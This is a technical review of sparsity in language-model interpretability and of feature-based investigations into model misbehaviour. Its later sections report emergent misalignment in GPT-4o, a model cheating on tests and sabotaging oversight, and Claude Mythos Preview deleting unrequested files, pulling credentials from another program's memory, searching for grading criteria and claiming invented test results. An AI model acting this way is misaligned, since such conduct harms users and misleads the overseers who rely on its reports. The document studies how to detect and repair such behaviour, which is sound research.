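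## Measurements of sparsity: how many units a behaviour depends on

A sparse linear screen can return a short, reliable list only if the behaviour depends on few units. Researchers who call a network sparse may mean this, or that few units are active at any moment, or that few interactions matter. None of these claims implies another. For example, a network might use 50 of its 10,000 neurons on each prompt. If no two prompts share a neuron, the behaviour involves all 10,000 after 200 prompts, and no short list covers it. Likewise, ten important units could take part in one interaction or in a thousand.

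### How many neurons each token needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs at each token. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

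inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. For an interaction search, the number matters more than the share, because twenty times as many neurons form about 400 times as many pairs.

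Neither measurement shows how many neurons a behaviour depends on. The kept neurons differ from token to token, and an average over ordinary text can hide a large change in a rare behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) likewise argues that the choice of prompts matters when judging how interpretable a network is.

### Whether the same units recur across examples

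*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether different examples of a task rely on the same units, and whether those units matter more to that task than to others. It used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the task with Mary and John, looking up an object's colour in a passage, easier science questions, and harder science questions.

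For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani made an altered version with a different answer. They scored each unit by how much its activation differed between the two versions, multiplied by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability. Each example's circuit was the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores, and the task's circuit was the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For comparison, they also removed random units, matched in number and kind, and the circuits of the other five tasks.

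They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the part of each layer that contains its neurons) as the units, and once with single neurons. With heads and blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit, but removing it hurt performance on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With neurons, it covered only 3.9 per cent, but removing it hurt performance by 29.4 points more. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

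For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also tested SAE features:

| Gemma-2-2B | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average size of a task circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Share of an example's circuit covered by the task circuit | 91–100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another's | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

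The method partly explains the high figures for heads and blocks. Each circuit in Gemma-2-2B had places for 24 units (ten per cent of 234, rounded up), and the model's 26 MLP blocks took nearly all of them in every task. The circuits for different tasks could therefore hardly differ, and removing any one of them disabled most of the network's MLP blocks. The random control has a related problem, because the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contained all 28 MLP blocks and left none for a random set of the same kind.

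A block can also be important because of very few of its neurons. If a task needed one neuron from each of Gemma's 26 blocks, it would depend on every block but on only 0.01 per cent of the neurons. A second task could need a different neuron from each block, and a screen of whole blocks would give the same result for both.

The results for neurons and SAE features are more informative. Removing a task's own features or neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's set reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. The units are therefore fairly specific to a task, though far from exclusive to it. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but much of that difference comes from the cut-off. Li and Subramani selected 10 per cent of all neurons, but only 10 per cent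 of the features that differed between the two versions of a prompt, which is a much shorter list.

A screen over many prompts can miss features that matter in individual prompts, as the task with Mary and John shows. In Gemma-2-2B, at least half of the examples shared 256 features, and removing them all left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own highest-scoring features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A regression over many prompts would give each feature that selects the name a small average effect and might drop them all. A researcher could avoid this by grouping features by role, for instance with one column for whichever feature represents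 the correct name.

Changing the ranking method altered the selected units more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the work with relevance patching, which computes the gradient by different rules. For the same task, 23 per cent of the heads and blocks selected by either method were selected by both. Under the first method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent on the same measure. The contrast between blocks and neurons held under both methods, but a researcher should not treat either method's selection as the set of units that a behaviour depends on.

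Li and Subramani fixed the size of each example's circuit in advance, so their study measures how often units recur, not how many a behaviour needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more direct figure for one task in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. This is compatible with the low recurrence on other tasks, because a verb is either singular or plural and the same neurons can serve on every prompt, whereas a model that completes a sentence with a name has to choose among many names.

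### Networks trained to have few connections

The number of units also depends on how the network was trained. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two existing models further with a penalty on attention connections, which pass information from one position in a text to another. The penalty increased while the model's loss stayed below a set limit. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its possible connections, and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44 per cent. Loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B.

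Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads and connections by the effect of replacing each one's activation, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the correct answer. The retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections than the originals. So finding that an ordinary model uses many units for a task does not prove that the task requires that many.

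This makes the sparsity assumption true instead of testing it. It suits researchers who can retrain the model before studying it. It is less useful for explaining a particular error in a model already in use, because the retrained model may reach the same answer in a different way.

### AND and OR interactions among ten words

Several papers from 2026 report that few interactions matter when a language model predicts a word. They hide words of a prompt in every possible combination and record the log-odds of a chosen next word. With v(L) as the response when only the words in L are visible, the AND effect of a set S is

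$$I_S=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

The AND effect of a set S counts only when every word in S is visible. In the earlier example, the sentiment score was 1 with neither "never" nor "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails", and 2 with both. The AND effects are −2 for "never", −3 for "fails" and 6 for the pair. Adding them to the starting value of 1 gives 2, the score with both words visible. An OR effect counts when at least one word in the set is visible, so it can describe words that substitute for each other.

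Evidence about the model comes from how few effects are needed to match its output closely. The sum of all the effects reproduces the output for every combination of hidden words, but this is true of any function, even one that returns random numbers.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* varies ten words in each prompt and holds the rest fixed, which takes 1,024 runs per prompt. It uses 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and reports 50 to 150 sizeable interactions per prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest 3 or 5 per cent of interactions matched the outputs on all masked versions with little error. With ten words there are 2,048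 AND and OR effects, so 3 and 5 per cent are about 61 and 102 effects.

That is few compared with 2,048 but many compared with ten words, which form only 45 pairs. All ten words could be involved, in which case screening could not discard any of them. The percentage is also weak evidence about longer prompts, because 3 per cent of the possible effects among 30 words would be about 64 million. The 200 Fourier coefficients that sufficed for a 400-word review are stronger evidence that few interactions matter.

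The procedure also creates some of the sparsity. It splits each output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimises the effects' total absolute size, which is the same type of penalty as in the LASSO. Because there are about twice as many effects as outputs, this penalty can set roughly half the effects to zero whatever the outputs are. Reaching 5 per cent requires more sparsity than that, and running the procedure on shuffled outputs would show how much more.

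The papers also cite a theorem that guarantees few sizeable interactions under three conditions. All averages are relative to the response with every word hidden:

- No interaction involves more than a fixed number of words.
- The average response rises as more words become visible.
- The average does not fall too steeply as words disappear. With m′ words visible it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m words, for some positive constant p.

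The first condition alone removes most possible interactions. If none involves more than three of ten words, only 175 AND effects remain. The second condition does not hold for the words "never" and "fails", because the average score drops from 1 with no words to −1.5 with one, then rises to 2 with both. The third does not hold for a behaviour that needs three words together, because the average is zero when only one or two words are visible, even though a single AND effect describes that behaviour completely. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for sparsity, and a researcher still has to measure how sparse the interactions are.

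A short list of interactions can also be unstable. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the format of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and compared the sizeable interactions before and after. They called an interaction stable if it kept its sign and its size neither more than doubled nor fell by more than half. When the model's answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed sign and at most 6.8 per cent were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions were unstable. Interactions involving few words were the most stable.

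Many of the less stable interactions may have little net effect. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, two models given the same prompt typically shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. Those found in only one model tended to involve more words and largely cancelled each other out. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of desired answers mostly removed interactions of this kind, within about the first 1,000 training steps. Interactions that recur across formats and models are therefore a better starting point for a researcher looking for mechanisms.

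### Why the count depends on the choice of units

Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction in the activations of a layer:

$$y=v^{\top}h=\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_ih_i$$

Here h holds the n activations and v is a direction of length 1. If v is one of the researcher's units, a single unit explains the behaviour. If the researcher uses the n individual activations as units, and v is spread evenly over them, each has a coefficient of 1/√n. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations between layers, so each coefficient would be about 0.02. If the activations varied independently and had equal variance, each would explain 1/2,304 of the variance in the behaviour. As with the rotated SAE features, only the coordinates have changed. The reverse is also possible, where one neuron explains the behaviour and hundreds of SAE features each explain part of it.

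SAE training favours directions that are rarely active, but models also use some directions that are often active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and often on up to half of them. Some of these features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others raise the probability of all words that begin with a certain letter, or regulate how widely the model spreads probability across possible next words.

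To check whether such dense features are an artifact of SAE training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions they occupy from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarely active features, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Interventions also showed that some dense features affect the model's predictions. For example, removing one pair made the model more certain of its predictions.

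Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features to represent a single line. Some pairs in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the text. The two features of one pair corresponded to healthcare and a press conference in one passage, and to facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in another. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered with such pairs, a language model used as a judge could usually match the continuation to one of the two features when given examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, its judgement was uncertain in 53 to 80 per cent of cases. A regression over many texts would average these different roles.

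Other quantities may need several dimensions. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). The two coordinates describe every day, but both are nonzero on every day except Monday. An SAE could instead have seven features, one for each day, with only one active at a time. This description uses more units, but fewer of them are active on most days. If a behaviour occurs only on Mondays, the Monday feature predicts it perfectly. The best weighted sum of the two coordinates explains only a third of its variance, and a LASSO would drop the second coordinate because its correlation with Monday is zero.

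Neurons are the network's own units, but for years many researchers avoided them because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In a famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this explanation was wrong for that model, InceptionV1. When researchers first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Later changes to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

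*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Part 2* reports that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

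These results make neurons better candidates for a screen because a researcher can interpret the ones it selects, but the list may still be long. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented related concepts. There are at least two possible reasons, with different consequences for a screen. The neurons may be backups for one another, which gives each a small main effect when most of the others are in place. Or each may add a little to the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, as the 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B do. In that case, a regression on the lead could find them all with enough runs.

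### What a LASSO returns when many small effects add up

If a behaviour is the sum of equal effects from 10,000 units, and each unit is present in a random half of 2,000 runs, then each unit's true correlation with the response is 0.01. The sampling error of each estimated correlation is about 0.022, so a LASSO with a penalty strong enough to keep only 100 units selects them mostly by chance. Two experiments of the same size would have only about one selected unit in common.

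The result can still look convincing, because the 100 units would explain about a third of the variance when refitted to the runs used to select them. They actually account for 1 per cent, which is the most they could explain in new runs. Adaptive weights would not help. Testing the units on held-out runs would expose the problem, as would repeating the selection on fresh runs and comparing the lists.

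Ridge regression, which keeps every unit, does better here. With a very small penalty, it would explain about 20 per cent of the variance in new runs, because 2,000 runs give a fifth of the information needed to estimate 10,000 coefficients. With well over 10,000 runs, an ordinary regression could estimate all the coefficients. This is how Shah, Ilyas and Mądry could predict much of GPT-2's response from 64,512 components without assuming that only a few mattered.

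## Investigations of real misbehaviour: rank the features, then test them

OpenAI and Anthropic have each used SAE features to find out why one of their own models misbehaved. OpenAI's researchers scored every feature with a measure that is quick to compute, kept the highest-scoring features, and steered the model with them one at a time. The ranking selects variables, as the adaptive LASSO does, and steering takes the place of BART. Steering shows directly whether a feature can change the behaviour, but testing features one at a time doesn't show what they do in combination.

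### The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning (briefly training) OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

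The response variable was the share of answers to 44 test prompts that another model graded as malicious or as promoting illegal or unethical acts. The features came from an SAE for GPT-4o's middle layer. For each feature, the researchers averaged its activation over the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much this average rose across nine misaligned models. They then narrowed the list in three steps:

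| Selected by | Features left | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2.1 million | 2.2 trillion |
| Largest rise in activation | 1,000 | 499,500 |
| Strongest effect when steering at a fixed strength | 40 | 780 |
| Strongest effect when steering at a strength adapted to each feature | 10 | 45 |

The fixed strength was 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. For each of the 40 remaining features, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent.

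Four of the final ten features ranked in the top 100 for rise in activation, and the other six ranked between 249 and 573. A screen that kept only the top 100 would have missed those six. Nobody looked below rank 1,000, so that range may also contain effective features.

The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona", because it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm.

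Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. When the researchers steered the original model towards the toxic persona, its loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours a stronger feature, even if nothing else in the model changes.

The ranking and the steering tests used the same 44 prompts, so some features may rank highly only because of those prompts. Wang and colleagues made two partial checks. First, they repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data. The four strongest features were again in the top 100, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. Second, they steered on a broader set of 179 prompts, which partly overlapped with the original 44. On this set, steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual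 errors. Steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors.

### The assistant feature that the first ranking missed

A LASSO keeps large coefficients of either sign, but the first study ranked features only by how much their activation rose, so it missed a very effective repair. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The one with the largest fall is normally most active at the start of the assistant's answer. When the researchers restored it by steering, fewer than 1 per cent of each misaligned model's answers were misaligned, and fewer than 1 per cent were incoherent.

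*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) keeps the 200 features that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each field. It also cancels out changes that come from the subject matter alone, such as a rise in features about cars after training on car advice. The researchers then read a description of each feature and favour features related to harmful content, deception, mockery or refusal, especially if they appear in the rankings for several fields. This makes the list easier to interpret, but a feature with a large effect and an innocent-sounding description could drop out.

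### Ranking by attribution instead of activation

A feature's activation can change a great deal without affecting the behaviour. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoid both problems by ranking features within the misaligned model. They used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt in each pair. For feature i at token t of the prompt, they computed the attribution

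$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here a is the model's activations at that token, ā is their average over many other prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. The result estimates how much the loss would rise, and so how much less likely the answer would become, if the feature were at its average level. The researchers averaged this estimate over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the same quantity for the acceptable answer.

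Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and raising it by one unit lowers the loss on the misaligned answer by 0.4 and increases the loss on the acceptable answer by 0.2. Multiplying these effects by 2 gives attributions of 0.8 and −0.4, a difference of 1.2. Setting the feature to its average should therefore divide the ratio of the misaligned answer's probability to the acceptable answer's by about 3.3. A feature for cars might be just as active, but its score is zero if it affects both losses equally.

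Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered separately with each of the 100 features that had the largest attribution difference, and with each of the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Guo, Li and Chen likewise found that gradients selected more influential features than most activation-based rankings did.

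The result was similar for a second behaviour, tested on 148 pairs of answers, in which a model endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature came first in both attribution rankings and had the strongest steering effect on both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. The feature is most active on heated political argument, and steering towards it makes the model's language aggressive and extreme.

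The researchers tested the features on newly sampled answers but do not report whether the prompts were also new. Like other gradient estimates, the formula is inaccurate when the response is strongly curved. It also gives a low score to a feature that could change the behaviour strongly but is near its average in the chosen prompts.

### Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model. Early versions sometimes took destructive actions while working on code, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before such an action, had the model continue from there many times, and measured how steering changed the rate of destructive actions.

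Here the researchers chose features by judgement instead of ranking them. They picked SAE features whose descriptions seemed relevant, along with directions for emotions and personality traits, which they found by comparing activations on contrasting texts. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Activations in unsteered transcripts followed the same pattern on average, with more positive emotion and less caution just before a destructive action.

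Another experiment shows how a linear screen could miss an influential feature. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials to sign its code and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Steering in either direction along a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made such attempts less common. The model did the task by ordinary means under negative steering, and more often called the task unsafe and refused under positive steering.

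Suppose the model searched for credentials in 60 per cent of runs without steering and in 10 per cent with steering in either direction. The straight line that best fits these three points is flat, so a LASSO would drop the feature. A tree could fit the pattern with two splits on that feature alone, so this is a curved main effect and need not involve an interaction.

In some other settings, moderate positive steering instead made the unwanted action more common, and only stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the idea of the action and its wrongness, and that the representation of wrongness triggers a refusal once the feature is strong enough. These opposite effects could cancel out when averaged over prompts.

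Anthropic also found no clear correlation between a feature's steering effect and the change in its activation over post-training, the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. Some features' steering effects changed during this training too. These results weaken the case for ranking features by activation change, which worked for GPT-4o after a short fine-tuning on one kind of data. Wang and colleagues had warned that longer and broader training might be harder to analyse. For Mythos Preview, a simple text search of the training data for phrases from the bad behaviour was sometimes enough to find examples that had reinforced it.

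### Reading activations without a list of features

Some behaviours may have no single feature to rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that researchers could not use SAE features to measure whether the model was aware during training that a grader would assess its work. They suspected that the SAEs lacked the relevant features or that their method of interpreting them was inadequate, and they linked both possibilities to grader awareness being a "complex, compositional concept".

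They also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns the activations at a token into a written description, and a set of steering directions. Each direction was the difference between activations on a prompt about writing code and on a similar prompt that also mentioned grading or a judge. Steering against grader awareness reduced habits such as presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, but it mostly affected the style of the model's work rather than its substance.

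Such a direction combines everything that differs between the two prompts, so it can change many features at once without anyone having to list them. But it changes them in fixed proportions and doesn't show which ones matter or whether they interact. A two-stage search might show this, using the NLA's judgement of grader awareness as the response and SAE features as the units. It would fail if the SAE lacked the necessary features.

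Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how an AI investigator used an NLA to examine transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Claude grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups. In one transcript, the model could not run code but claimed that the second version of a game strategy had won in its tests. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had internally represented these results as invented.

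This method does not rank features or search for interactions. Because an NLA receives all the activations at a token, its description can reflect a combination of features that nobody thought to test. But NLAs sometimes invent details, and a description does not show that what it describes caused the behaviour.

### Combinations that single tests miss

None of these investigations searched for interactions between features. Wang and colleagues note that researchers may need to study how the features interact to understand how they drive behaviour. Their results give a reason to do so, because each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behaviours that no single feature reproduced. Several features were active in each model, and their effects might add up or depend on one another.

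Unlike a linear screen, a ranking by activation change does not require a feature to have a main effect. If fine-tuning strengthens two features that cause harm only together, both can reach the top 1,000. The study is more likely to lose them at the next step, when it steers with each feature alone. Whether a single test can detect such a pair depends on the model in which the researcher runs it. Suppose that neither feature is active in the original model and both are active in the misaligned one:

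| How the pair works | Activating one feature in the original model | Suppressing one feature in the misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough (OR) | misbehaviour appears | no change |
| Both features are needed (AND) | no change | misbehaviour disappears |

A researcher who keeps every feature that passes either test would find both kinds of pair. Wang and colleagues chose their 40 features by activating them in the original model, so they could have missed an AND pair.

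The assistant feature may be part of an interaction. Restoring features of this kind repaired the misaligned models, but suppressing them in the original model often caused little misalignment. This fits an interaction in which losing the assistant persona matters mainly when a harmful persona is active. The interaction cannot be a strict AND rule, because the toxic persona alone was enough to make the original model misbehave. It might also disappear if misalignment were measured on a scale other than the share of bad answers.

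A researcher could measure this interaction in the original model by activating the toxic persona and suppressing the assistant feature, separately and together. Testing all 45 pairs among the ten final features would also be feasible, since Wang and colleagues had already tested about 1,600 settings (1,000 features at one strength and 40 of them at 15 strengths). The pairs would need weaker steering than the single features, because steering two directions at full strength could make the answers incoherent. Steering effects in Llama were far from additive, so the single-feature results would predict the effects of pairs poorly.

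### When one feature is enough

A feature can serve as a warning sign without fully explaining the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, although some of those models had also been used to rank the features. Its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, when answers to the test prompts still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

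The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, though some of those models gave harmful replies that were often barely coherent. Wang and colleagues think those replies have a different cause, which an alarm based on this feature alone would miss.

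Anthropic used single features on a larger scale to flag transcripts while training Mythos Preview. Its system flagged a transcript when the activation of a feature for a concept such as deception was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched its files for the grading criteria of its task. Many flagged transcripts were uninteresting, for example because the model was only reading about deception, so an automated filter and then people had to check them.

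One feature can also be enough to repair a model, as the assistant persona showed, though more training may be even simpler. Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, even though the misalignment came from code.

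These successes come from an unusually easy case, in which Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehaviour was, could easily reproduce and grade it, and had a copy of the model from before the short fine-tuning that caused it. They expected misaligned features to be among the most noticeable changes. A pair search would be more useful for a behaviour that persists after the researcher suppresses each leading feature separately, because those features may replace one another.
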